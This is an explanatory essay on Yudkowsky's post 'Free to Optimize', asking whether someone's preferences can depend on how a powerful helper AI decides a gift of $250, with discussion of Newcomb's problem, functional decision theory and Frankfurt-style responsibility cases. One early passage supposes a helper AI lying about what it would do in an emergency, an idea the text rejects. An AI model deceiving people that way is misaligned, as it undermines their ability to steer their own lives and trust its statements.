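# Whether a person's utility function can depend on how a helper reaches its decision, and not only on the outcome

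## What is the case that raises the question?

A utility function represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each thing the person ranks, with higher numbers for things the person prefers. Textbook examples mostly rank outcomes, such as a sum of money or a cured patient. But people may also care how an outcome came about, including how a helper that contributed to it reached its decision. The question is whether a utility function can sensibly take the helper's decision process into account.

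An everyday example introduces most of the terms. A parent pays $120 into a student's bank account on the last day of the month, bringing the balance to $500. The payment is the parent's *action*. The *policy* is the rule for what the parent would pay in every case, which here is whatever brings the balance up to $500, however much the student has spent. The *algorithm* is the internal procedure the parent uses to work out the payment. One parent might look up the balance and subtract it from $500. Another might know the student so well that she can predict the payment three weeks ahead. If both would pay the same amount in every case, they follow the same policy but run different algorithms.

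The *narrow outcome* is the $500 balance alone. The *comprehensive outcome* is that balance together with the process that produced it, in this case $380 of the student's own money and a $120 gift. A preference between two end states is *path-dependent* if it varies with how they were reached, as when the student prefers $500 of savings to $500 that a parent has topped up. A result shows *counterfactual dependence* on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different result. The student's closing balance does not depend on thrift in this way, because a spendthrift month would also have ended at $500. What the student bought and how much the parent had to pay do depend on it.

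### Help from a much stronger agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, set out the case in the blog post *Free to Optimize*. It was posted on 2 January 2009 (UTC), according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong.

The post belongs to Fun Theory, a series Yudkowsky wrote between December 2008 and January 2009 about what would make a future worth living in. His introduction to the series takes up a complaint, made by George Orwell and others, that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky thinks a good life (he uses the Greek word *eudaimonia*) has many ingredients, including doing things for oneself. His summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), includes a law drawn from the January post, that people should make their own destinies and should not live lives so choreographed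 that they no longer need to plan them.

Toby Ord asked in a comment on the post whether a person could be in the same brain state in two situations but have more fun in one of them. Yudkowsky answered that this was fair to say, since it could depend on whether the person they love is real or a mindless puppet. So "fun" in this series does not mean a pleasant feeling. The $250 case needs this assumption about fun, because the person may feel exactly the same whatever the helper had in mind.

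Yudkowsky uses *optimization* to mean squeezing the future towards the possibilities one prefers. On this account, another agent helps you when it squeezes your future in roughly the direction you were already pushing it. Human helpers cannot foresee everything you will do, so they leave slack that you can use for yourself. Even so, Yudkowsky observes that some parents help so much that their children never grow strong. He mentions children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, who still have things to do but little need to do them.

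Yudkowsky sees two dangers in a far more capable helper. Its help may be so strong that it removes the links between a good result and the person's own choices, or the person may believe the help is so reliable that they stop exerting themselves. The second danger depends on belief, so a clever enough helper might deal with it by lying about what it would do in an emergency. Yudkowsky rejects the lie because people are allowed to have preferences about the world as well as about their own states of mind, and someone may want to actually steer their own life, not just believe that they do. The case he then describes is about the first danger, in which the links would be lost whether or not the person knew it.

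### The gift of $250

The helper is an extremely powerful AI that knows your mind and your surroundings. It predicts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, but it wants you to make at least $1,000,000. So it gives you $250, and you earn the other $999,750 just as you would have without it. Yudkowsky then asks to what extent you have lived by your own strength.

He considers two answers, which he calls the first view and the second view. The first view is based on dollar amounts. You made 99.975 per cent of the money, and the AI contributed 0.025 per cent.

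On the second view, if you had done nothing, the AI would have given you the whole $1,000,000. Your effort to steer your own future was therefore an illusion, since "my future was already determined to contain $1,000,000". This AI is a *floor helper*, meaning that it gives whatever brings the person up to a set sum. Yudkowsky states the rule only for the case of complete idleness, but on the second view it plainly covers the cases in between as well.

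An imagined bystander objects that physics is deterministic, so the future was already settled with or without the AI. On the second view, this objection fails because a person is part of physics, and when that person determines their own future, physics determines it through them. The AI, however, looks over the alternatives and picks the result before the person can, so on this view the future no longer depends counterfactually on the person's decisions.

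On the first view, the claim that the final sum doesn't depend on your work is plainly false. The AI gave you $250 and left, so if you had not worked after that, you would have ended with $250.

On the second view, the answer is that it "one-boxes" on Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about choices that someone else has already predicted. In the version in Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, online by February 2008, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take box B alone, and it has been right in all 100 observed cases. It has left by the time you choose. People who take both boxes reason that the contents can no longer change,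 so both boxes must hold $1,000 more than box B does. This reasoning follows *causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what the act itself causes, and which Yudkowsky describes as the dominant view in the field. One-boxers, including Yudkowsky, take only box B and point out that everyone who did so became a millionaire, while everyone who took both boxes got $1,000.

The link to the $250 is that the helper, like Omega, acts on a forecast of what you will do. The first view holds the gift fixed and imagines you idle: you end with $250. The second view imagines a different decision on your part, and lets the forecast change along with it. Had your decision been to do no work, the AI would have foreseen that, and would have given you $1,000,000 in place of $250. (The post at first had the second view citing the wrong answer to Newcomb's problem. Readers caught it, and Yudkowsky replied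 that he had muddled "take box two" with "take two boxes".)

The next argument for the first view is meant to show that this way of counting leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose the AI had guaranteed you the $1,000,000 through a general policy of simply giving it to you, and you had earned your $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. Did that AI, a *flat-grant helper*, interfere less with your life than the one that gave you $250? The question is sarcastic, but on the second view the answer is yes, because every dollar you earned raised your total by a dollar. On that view, the larger gift helped you more and "constrained your destiny less".

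Suppose instead that the AI had done exactly the same thing because it wanted you to make exactly $1,999,750. This *target helper* gives the same $1,000,000 to the same person, who does the same work and ends with the same total. People who hold the second view still concede that the difference matters. The remaining dispute is about how the AI decided on the size of the gift, since the size itself is the same in both cases.

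### The objection and the reply

On the first view, this is "a bit scary", for reasons unrelated to the usual disputes over Newcomb's problem. The worry is that your utility function has become "path-dependent on the detailed cognition" of your helper, here called a Friendly AI. *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose designers have carefully chosen its goals so that it acts for people's good.

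Two comparisons support the charge. You would not have complained if the AI had been able to give only $250, so that the gift was the same whatever you did (a *fixed-gift helper*). You also would not have minded if the AI had arrived at $250 by a process that forecast the final result in less detail, even though you admit that your decisions may be highly predictable in principle. In both cases you receive $250 and earn $999,750. On the first view, your utility function therefore depends not only on the outcome and the AI's actions, but also on the exact algorithm by which the AI reaches the same decision, and it is hard to see how a "poor Friendly AI" is supposed to help someone like that.

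If you cared only about the sum of money, the AI could search for the gift that produced the best sum. If you also disliked certain actions, it could leave those out of the search. But if you object to the searching itself, the AI can find a gift that suits you perfectly and spoil it by having searched so hard. The worry is whether anyone could act on such a preference for your benefit. The dialogue doesn't claim that the preference is unstable or that it would lead you into contradictory choices. "Unstable" is a later interpretation of "scary", and that separate charge needs its own argument.

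The last objection from the first view is that the whole reason for one-boxing was that you only care about what works. This is a fair objection to raise from Yudkowsky's earlier essay, which defends one-boxing partly on the ground that Omega pays people for the choice it predicts, whatever reasoning leads them to it. He contrasts Omega with an imagined being that rewards only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, and pays nothing to people who make the same choice for another reason. Omega, he writes, "just cares where we go, not how we got there". The second view's complaint about the helper, however, seems to be entirely about how the helper reached its decision.

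Someone who holds the second view grants the point but draws a distinction. Sometimes people care only about what works. If the task were to cure cancer, it would not matter how the cure came about, or whether a person or the AI found it. Living one's own life is different because the journey is part of what a person wants, which is why people care whether a million dollars comes from their own efforts or is handed to them. The holder of this view adds, "My utility function is not up for grabs." If a person does not want an outside agent to optimize them too hard, the agent has to respect that, even when the preference depends on details of how the agent makes its decisions.

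The line about the utility function also comes from the earlier essay, and its use there explains why a one-boxer can give this reply. Yudkowsky was answering an argument, which he attributes to McGee, that people must put an upper limit on their utility or else be exposed to sets of bets that are sure to lose. He refused to give up what he valued to protect a method of choosing, and said that if the method loses, we should discard it and not change the definition of winning. One-boxing is a method for getting what you want. It doesn't restrict what you may want, so you can want to steer your own life just as you can want money. The first view's last objection therefore fails. But its main question, how anyone could help such a person, remains unanswered, because the second view's only answer is that the AI must find a way.

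The second view also includes the point that decisions come from algorithms. An AI that was not calculating exactly what it took to bring you up to $1,000,000 would probably not have given you exactly $250. A difference in how a helper thinks will therefore tend to change what it gives, so a person who minds the thinking is reacting to something that is not wholly hidden. But this is only a tendency, and it does not apply when two helpers give the same amount, as in the first view's $1,999,750 example.

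Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with the second view and then sides with it himself, calling the desire not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent one of the "structurally nontrivial aspects of human morality". He then proposes a form of help that works through stable rules. One commenter repeated that the future still depends strongly on your actions, since you either work and grow rich or sit idle on a fortune. The same commenter doubted that anyone who gave little thought to how they themselves became wealthy would care so much about how the AI had chosen its gift. Another reader accepted the preference but thought the dialogue had misdescribed it. This reader asked whether it would be clearer to say that the preference depends on what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard, without mentioning the AI's algorithm.

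## What exactly differs between one helper and another?

If that last reader is right, the preference is about something more ordinary than an AI's inner workings. In the $250 case, you might care about the narrow outcome, the helper's action, its policy, or its algorithm.

The helper's algorithm and available money determine its policy. The policy and your earnings determine the gift, and the gift and your earnings determine your final sum. You can't work backwards, because many different gifts can leave someone with $1,000,000, many policies include a gift of $250 to a person who earns $999,750, and many algorithms produce the same policy.

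### What one more dollar of work adds

Let e stand for the money you earn by your own work. The four helpers from the dialogue then look like this:

| Helper | Total if you earn e | Gift at e = $999,750 | Total at e = $999,750 | Total at e = 0 | One more earned dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | the larger of e and $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 (below $1,000,000) |
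| Fixed-gift | e + $250 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1 |
| Flat-grant | e + $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| Target | $1,999,750, for any e up to that sum | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

If you earn $999,750, nothing that happens to you will distinguish the floor helper from the fixed-gift helper. The same is true of the flat-grant and target helpers. So anyone who accepts the fixed-gift helper but objects to the floor helper must care about something other than the final sum and the gift.

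The last column shows a candidate for that something, the *added-dollar measure*. This is the amount by which your total rises when you earn one more dollar and the helper adjusts its gift as its policy requires. The idea comes from the remark in the dialogue that, with a flat grant, every dollar you earned was a real added dollar. The measure groups the floor helper with the target helper, and the fixed-gift helper with the flat-grant helper, as the second view does.

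The first view's measure, the share of the money you earned, groups the helpers differently. This share is nearly 100 per cent with the floor and fixed-gift helpers and just under half with the other two, so it depends only on the size of the gift. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* defended this measure, arguing that how much the AI helped depends on how much you would have made without it. That amount is $999,750, so the commenter concluded that the help was worth $250 and the first view is correct.

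That is a good measure of help, but it doesn't measure how much control you have over the result. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter on cause and effect, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. You can apply this test to the helper or to your own work. Without the floor helper, you would have had $250 less, but without your work, you would still have had $1,000,000, provided that the helper had foreseen your idleness and given more. Both can be true, so there is also no contradiction in saying that the flat-grant helper gives more help and constrains you less.

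The added-dollar measure has two limits. First, it lets the gift change with your decision. If the gift is held fixed, as on the first view, an extra dollar of work is worth a dollar with every helper in the table. Which comparison is right is a separate dispute. Second, the measure covers only the total. Under the floor policy, your effort still decides how much of the $1,000,000 is your own money, from none of it to nearly all. That leaves you a good deal of control if you want to be self-made, but not if you want the size of your fortune to depend on your work.

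### A helper with a blurry forecast

One of the first view's comparisons involves a helper that predicts the final result in less detail. The dialogue doesn't describe what such a helper would do, but the helper might round your future earnings down to the nearest $100,000 and give you the difference between that figure and $1,000,000. If you were going to earn $999,750, it would forecast $900,000 and give you $100,000, so you would end with $1,099,750.

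This helper gives the same $100,000 to anyone who earns between $900,000 and $999,999, so within that band you keep each extra dollar you earn. But when your earnings reach the next multiple of $100,000, the gift falls by $100,000 and your total drops back to $1,000,000. Unless you earn at least $1,100,000 yourself, your total stays between $1,000,000 and just under $1,100,000. Earning $999,750 leaves you with $99,750 more than earning nothing would, or about ten cents for each dollar earned. Had you earned $250 more, you would have received no gift and finished $99,750 worse off.

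The size of the rounding step makes a large difference (counting in whole dollars):

| Forecast rounds down to the nearest | Gift at e = $999,750 | Total at e = $999,750 | Totals within reach if e is below $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 only |
| $250 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 to just under $1,000,250 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,099,750 | $1,000,000 to just under $1,100,000 |
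| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 to just under $2,000,000 |

With the smallest step, this helper is the same as the floor helper. With the largest, it can't distinguish a person who earns $999,750 from one who earns nothing, so it gives everyone below a million the full $1,000,000, as the flat-grant helper would. Making the forecast blurrier gradually turns one policy into the other. A person who prefers the blurrier helper may therefore just prefer the policy that a blurry forecast produces, and may have no opinion about forecasting itself.

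In the dialogue, the less detailed process still produces a gift of $250. Rounding to the nearest $250 would do that but would hardly satisfy anyone who holds the second view, because all your work together could then change the total by less than $250. A better fit is a helper that bases its forecast on facts your effort can't change, such as the average earnings of people with your training. If that average were $999,750, the helper would give you $250 however hard you worked. For your purposes, this is a fixed-gift helper, and its policy also differs from the floor helper's.

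### From the algorithm to the policy

The case for leaving the algorithm out is strong. One way to test it is to change a helper's policy while keeping its algorithm the same, and then change its algorithm while keeping its policy the same.

If the floor helper kept its goal and its detailed forecast of your life but had only $250 to spend, it would still calculate how far you will fall short of $1,000,000, but it could give you no more than $250. If you did nothing, you would end with $250. For any earnings up to $999,750, its gifts would match the fixed-gift helper's. Even on the first view, you would have no complaint if the AI could give only $250, although the helper would think in exactly the same way as before.

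A different helper could wait until you have finished earning and then make up any shortfall from $1,000,000, without forecasting anything or modeling your mind. Its algorithm would be very different from the original helper's, but it would follow the same floor policy, and an idle person would still end with $1,000,000. The second view's complaint would therefore apply just as strongly. In both tests, whether the complaint applies depends on the helper's policy.

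A follow-up comment suggested that it would be better still to ask whether the difference between the final outcomes is "commensurate with the difference in my actions". The first wording is about how the helper's actions would vary and this one is about how your results would vary, so they can lead to different judgments of the same helper. For example, a helper might give you a dollar for every dollar you earn. Its gift responds to your work just as closely as the floor helper's does, but in the opposite direction, so each dollar you earn adds two dollars to your total. You will dislike this gift if you dislike any gift that adjusts to your behaviour, but you may be happy with it if you want your results to reflect your work.

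The same wording also handles the blurry forecast better. With rounding to $100,000, one more dollar usually counts in full, so a check on a single dollar would miss the problem. Comparing a whole year's work with a year of idleness shows that about nine-tenths of your earnings made no difference to the total. The comment leaves open how much your earnings must change the total for the difference to be commensurate, which a helper would need to know. Ten cents on the dollar seems too little, but two dollars is not obviously too much.

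Another commenter offered a case, darker than that of the gifts nobody made, in which most people would care about an act that never took place. Y has a stake in a vote that X is about to cast but can't attend, so Y sets up a machine that will shoot X dead if X votes the wrong way. X votes the way Y wants, and the machine does nothing. When someone later discovers the machine, Y is presumably guilty of a serious crime, although the commenter was not sure which one. On this view, committing yourself to killing X in certain circumstances is about as serious as trying to kill X.

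The case makes a preference about policies look less eccentric, but Y also did something in the actual world by building a machine and pointing it at X's head. If there had been no machine, and Y had stood in the room fully resolved to shoot but never reached for a weapon, Y's policy would have been the same, but it is much less clear that Y would have wronged X to the same degree. The floor helper is closer to this version, because it leaves behind only $250 and the fact that it would have given more.

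### The same policy from different insides

Some preferences may still be about the algorithm itself. To find them, we need to compare helpers that would give the same gift in every case but use different methods to choose it.

Computer scientists make the same distinction between a policy and an algorithm. A policy corresponds to what they call a function, which matches each input with an output. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, two methods for sorting a list. They are different algorithms, but they perform the same function because both turn any given list into the same sorted list. An algorithm is more general than a program, because two programmers can write the same algorithm in different ways.

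It is hard to say exactly when two programs contain the same algorithm. At one extreme, any change in the code makes a new algorithm. At the other, two programs contain the same algorithm whenever they compute the same function, which would erase the difference between algorithm and policy. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same" and acknowledges that deciding which programs these are is partly subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, go further and argue that no rule for sorting programs into such classes will capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". A later work with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance between programs, based on the chains of changes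 that turn one into another without altering what it computes.

A sensible preference about algorithms has to depend on some feature of the helper's thinking, such as whether it simulated you or whether it cared about you, and ignore the rest. This is a problem for the first view's charge that your utility function depends on the "exact algorithm" the helper uses. Taken literally, the charge would mean that you might object if the helper did two steps of its addition in a different order, which nobody on either side has in mind.

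One such feature is how hard the helper searches. A floor helper might subtract your forecast earnings from $1,000,000 and get a gift of $250. Another might search much longer, predicting the result of every possible gift, one dollar at a time, until it reached $250. But Yudkowsky measures optimization by how narrowly an agent restricts the future, and both helpers restrict yours to the same single sum. So if you ask not to be "optimized too hard" in his sense, you are asking for a different policy, because a shorter search with the same result would not satisfy your request.

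A more serious difference is whether the helper simulates you. Suppose one floor helper looks up your gift in an enormous table that lists an amount for every set of circumstances you might be in. Another runs a detailed simulation of your year, hour by hour, and reads off what you earn. The two helpers always give the same amount. You might still dislike the simulation, perhaps because the helper has looked through your private thoughts, or because a simulation that detailed might be conscious. These worries are reasonable, but they concern privacy and the welfare of someone else. You have exactly as much control over your total with either helper. Whoever filled in the table may also have run the same simulations beforehand.

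Motives are harder to set aside. One floor helper tops you up because it wants you to be secure, and another does it to win a bet about the number of millionaires in your town. They give the same amounts for every value of e, but they could act differently if something other than your earnings changed. If a sudden fortune were likely to ruin your health, the caring helper would hold back, while the gambler would still pay. Much of what people value in a good motive may be what the helper would do in circumstances that have not come up. The policy already covers this if it specifies what the helper does in every circumstance, not just at every income.

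Suppose two helpers would act alike in all possible circumstances, but only one of them cares. If you still prefer the one who cares, your preference is about what goes on inside the helper. Whether people have such preferences is partly a question for experiment. Yudkowsky's preference for a real lover over a mindless puppet looks very similar. If the puppet would behave as the real person would in every situation, the two have the same policy. But the puppet feels nothing, and a description of what it would have done can't express that loss.

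A person who cares only about policies may still have good reason to ask about algorithms, because they can't tell from a single gift which policy produced it. The $250 in your account could have come from a floor helper or a fixed-gift helper. A participant in the LessWrong thread *i want to review fdt are my criticisms legitimate*, which discusses a theory of choice designed partly for problems like Newcomb's, made a similar point about predictors. If a predictor is a sealed box, all that matters is how well its output matches your choice, but people estimate that match by reasoning about the kind of computation inside. Similarly, someone who asks how the helper arrived at $250 may want evidence about what it would have given a lazier person.

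*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that there is no general procedure for determining whether two programs compute the same function. So even someone who could read two helpers' code might not be able to tell whether they had the same policy. This may be part of the appeal of simple, published rules. One commenter on *Free to Optimize* was about 99 per cent certain of preferring fixed rules for unemployment benefit to an official who decides case by case how much each person deserves. Even if the official always paid exactly what the rules would have paid, the claimant would be worse placed, because only the rules would let them work out the consequences of their choices in advance.

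### How much of the objection is left

The correction most weakens the claim that you judge a helper by its detailed cognition. In all three of the dialogue's comparisons, the helper you would accept has a different policy from the one you object to, or can easily be understood as having one. The second view therefore needs no preference about the algorithm to distinguish them. Preferences about motives or consciousness may require a preference about the algorithm, but someone can care about steering their own life without caring about a helper's motives or consciousness.

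To help you, the AI can think about you and compare policies as carefully as it likes, as long as it chooses one that lets your work really affect your total, such as the flat grant. Calling a gift fixed isn't enough. A floor helper might work out that you need $250, announce that the gift is now fixed, and promise never to change it. It is still a floor helper, because it would have announced a larger gift if you had been going to earn less.

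The correction doesn't affect the first view's point that your preference goes beyond the outcome and the helper's actions. Two people could do the same work, receive the same $250 and end with the same $1,000,000, and one of them would have the better life because of what a helper would have done if that person had been idle. This difference now depends on gifts that nobody gave, rather than on a hidden calculation as in the original charge. Someone who found it scary that a life could be worse when nothing in it had gone differently has no reason yet to feel reassured.

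## Did you steer your own future if the helper would have made up any shortfall?

Whether gifts you never received should trouble you depends on what would have happened if you had been idle. The two speakers in the dialogue agree about what did happen, but disagree about what would have happened in an idle year.

### Two ways to imagine an idle year

The first view holds the gift fixed, so an idle year leaves you with $250, while the second lets the forecast change with your decision, so you still get $1,000,000.

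Both pictures are odd. In the first, a helper that knows your mind has forecast earnings of $999,750 for someone who earns nothing. In the second, your account has received $1,000,000, although the statement shows $250. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* pointed out that changing a present decision in this way rewrites the past as well as the future, and asked whose idea of the change we should use.

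The choice between the two pictures matters only for some helpers:

| Helper | Total if you work | Total if idle, earlier events held fixed | Total if idle, forecast allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor helper that pays in advance | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| Floor helper that pays at the end of the year | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flat-grant helper | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
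| AI that forecasts but never gives anything | $999,750 | $0 | $0 |

The last row shows that being predictable doesn't reduce your control. The AI knows what you will earn, but your total still depends on your work in both pictures. Philosophers have made a similar point about divine foreknowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals someone's lunch. Even if God knew a billion years ago that Kurt would do it, that knowledge did not make him do it. On the second view, the problem is what the floor helper does with its forecast.

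The second row is awkward for the first view. If the helper waits until December and then makes up the shortfall, your idleness causes the larger gift, so even someone who holds all earlier events fixed must agree that your total didn't depend on your work. If the helper instead pays in January, based on an accurate forecast, everyone ends up with the same money. Yet the first view implies that paying eleven months earlier gives you back control of your future, which is strange. A defender of the first view can answer that the timing matters because once the January helper has gone, nobody will rescue you if you stop working.

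### Why a one-boxer lets the forecast change

Yudkowsky later developed the idea behind the second view's counterfactual into what he called *timeless decision theory*. He summarized it in one sentence in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, saying that you should choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out. If a predictor runs the same computation to work out what you will do, you should choose as though you controlled the predictor's result too.

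Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out a related theory more fully. They compare it with causal decision theory using a single formula for the expected utility of an option *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is how much you value an outcome *o*, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that *o* would happen if you chose *a*. You multiply the two for each possible outcome and add up the results. Causal and functional decision theorists can agree on every value of U, but they disagree about the hooked arrow, which stands for "if I chose this, that would happen".

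For a causal decision theorist, the arrow lets your act and its effects change while everything else stays fixed. For a functional decision theorist, it lets the output of your decision procedure change, along with everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence* and illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. If both happened to be pink, that would be a coincidence, and one could have been a different colour without the other changing.

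The floor helper's forecast is like the second calculator. The helper has a model of you that accurately predicts how hard you will work, using the same reasoning you use to decide. So when you imagine deciding to be idle, you must also imagine the model predicting that you will be idle, in which case the helper follows the floor policy and gives you $1,000,000. One-boxers already reason this way about the contents of box B, and it would be odd for them to stop when the predictor is a benefactor.

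Death in Damascus, another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, makes this way of counting more appealing. Death predicts perfectly where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Whichever you choose, you can say that you would have lived in the other city if Death's plans were held fixed, but Death would have gone there too if you had chosen it. It seems more natural to say that you can decide where you die but not whether you die. Similarly, the floor helper, though well-intentioned, lets you decide how you get to $1,000,000 but not whether you get at least that much.

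### What a causal decision theorist answers

A causal decision theorist will say that the money is already in your account and nothing you do now can change that. On this view, the success of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem doesn't prove that they reason well. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. He thinks it is rational to take both, because this guarantees you an extra $1,000, even though almost everyone who takes only one ends up with a million dollars.

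The transparent version is also closer to the helper's case if you have seen the $250. The predictor fills box B only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see that both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares would still take one box, but they acknowledge that most people think you should take both. Followers of *evidential decision theory*, on which you should choose the act that would be the best news, also think you should take both. They take one box in the ordinary problem, but once they can see the million, leaving the $1,000 behind is no longer good news. Similarly, if you know that you received $250 and the helper is very reliable but not infallible, then on learning that you will be idle, you should expect that you will probably end with $250. So taking one box in the ordinary problem doesn't quite commit you to the second view's counterfactual.

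Yudkowsky and Soares defend the stronger commitment with a case in which the predictor is also a helper. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if she expects you to pay her $1,000 when you get there. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing, but if you were the kind of person who wouldn't pay, she would have left you behind. Many people feel you should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is the same choice as leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box, and that our intuitions differ because of how the stories are told.

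The disagreement would also affect how you behaved if you knew about the floor policy in advance. Suppose you want money and dislike work. If you are a causal decision theorist, you reason that the gift is already settled and each dollar you earn will add to it, so you work all year, as the helper foresaw, and end with $1,000,000 after a gift of $250. If you are a functional decision theorist, you reason that you will have $1,000,000 whether you work or not, so you take the year off and end with the same amount. A causal decision theorist would object that, having already received $1,000,000, you could have worked and finished with $1,999,750. But nobody whom the helper forecasts correctly both receives $1,000,000 and works.

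A good method for making choices may still be a poor guide to describing a life afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which help evaluate options but need not describe real alternative worlds. A one-boxer could use these hypotheticals to choose and still say afterwards that work produced nearly all of the money. But this doesn't settle the matter for the first view either. In a deterministic world, you could no more have been idle than your decision procedure could have given a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to "controlling" a procedure's output applies equally to controlling a particular act.

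The causal decision theorist also has to accept part of the second view's objection, because choices you made before the forecast can causally affect it. If you had abandoned your training five years earlier, the helper would have seen this and given you more. If the helper reviews your prospects every January, you make most of your important choices before some later forecast, so even a two-boxer should agree that the helper cancels much of their effect on your wealth.

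### Is it inconsistent to care about the helper's algorithm?

The formula also helps answer the objection that one-boxers are supposed to care only about what works. One-boxing affects the arrow, while a wish to steer your own life belongs in U. But the objection is partly fair, because defenders of one-boxing often complain about problems that reward people for how they think.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this complaint to answer the objection that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrational people. They reply that it is a *fair problem*, which they informally describe as one where your beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on your behaviour in that problem. Omega's problem is fair in this sense, but the problem set by the being that pays only people who choose alphabetically is not. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves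 box B empty if she expects you to decide by tossing a coin. That version is not strictly fair, because it treats people differently even when they take the same box.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not have an exact definition of fairness. Suppose someone punishes anybody who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular agent. The punishment depends only on choices, but that agent will always lose. Still, the rough idea is clear enough to show that the one-boxer is committed to comparing methods of choosing on problems that don't reward a method just for being that method.

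This rule is for testing your own way of choosing, and it doesn't limit what you can want from other people. A chess player may judge her openings purely by how often they win and still mind if her opponent lost on purpose. She wanted to win a real game, and whether she did depends partly on her opponent's reasoning. Similarly, you can judge your own decision procedure by its results and count a fact about the helper among those results.

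The complaint about unfairness makes more sense from the helper's side. If you would welcome $250 from one algorithm but resent it from another that follows the same policy, the second helper faces an unfair problem, since nothing it does in any circumstances could satisfy you. But the dialogue's comparisons need only a preference about policies, which passes the test because you judge any two helpers the same if they would give the same amounts in every case. You are responding to what the helper would do if you were idle, much as the predictor with transparent boxes responds to what you would do if you saw both were full. Yudkowsky and Soares count that problem as fair. They also prefer a version of their theory in which agents choose whole policies, so a helper that reasoned as they recommend could take your preference into account.

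### Does it matter what someone was ready to do?

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made what looks like a powerful argument against the second view. He attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

In Frankfurt's best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to choose something else, he will make him choose that action, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part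 in what Jones did.

If Black's plan takes nothing away from Jones, it is hard to see why the helper's unused plan to give you $1,000,000 should make your efforts illusory. You worked for your own reasons, just as you would have without the helper.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. You have *guidance control* over an action if it comes from your own deliberation and that deliberation can respond to reasons. You have *regulative control* if you also have alternatives. In one of their examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a learner driver called Sally steers a car with two sets of controls to the right. If she had shown any sign of going another way, her instructor would have used the other controls to make the car go right. Sally guides the car, but she has no regulative control over whether it goes right. Fischer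 and Ravizza argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility if the other conditions for responsibility are met.

An influential reply to Frankfurt concerns the sign that tells Black what Jones is about to decide. If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, something before the decision has determined it, and people who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Either way, the critics say, the example doesn't show a responsible person without alternatives. This reply is less useful in Yudkowsky's dialogue, because the second view already accepts that a person can determine their own future in a deterministic world. But people who accept this don't have to accept Frankfurt's argument. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*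 also holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but argues that Frankfurt's stories are a bad argument and should not change the mind of anyone who starts with the common-sense principle.

For the second view, the difference between responsibility and control is more important. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer agreed with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having control. Someone who holds the second view can therefore give you full credit for a year's hard work and still say that you had no control over whether you ended with less than $1,000,000.

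Responsibility for a result may also differ from responsibility for an action. Suppose Black will make Jones vote Republican if Jones doesn't choose to, but Jones does so on his own. Jones seems responsible for voting that way. But the Republican would have had the extra vote whatever Jones decided, so some philosophers doubt that Jones is responsible for that result. Others disagree. William Rowe imagines that you throw a switch that sends a train down a track, where it kills a dog, and that someone else would have thrown the switch if you hadn't. Rowe thinks you are responsible for the dog's death, even though you couldn't have prevented it. If he is right, you can also take credit for becoming a millionaire when the helper would have made you one anyway.

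### A helper that acts first

Frankfurt's argument relies on everything happening just as it would have without Black, but without the helper you would have ended with $999,750. The helper also acts before you do, so it can't watch and step in only if you stop working.

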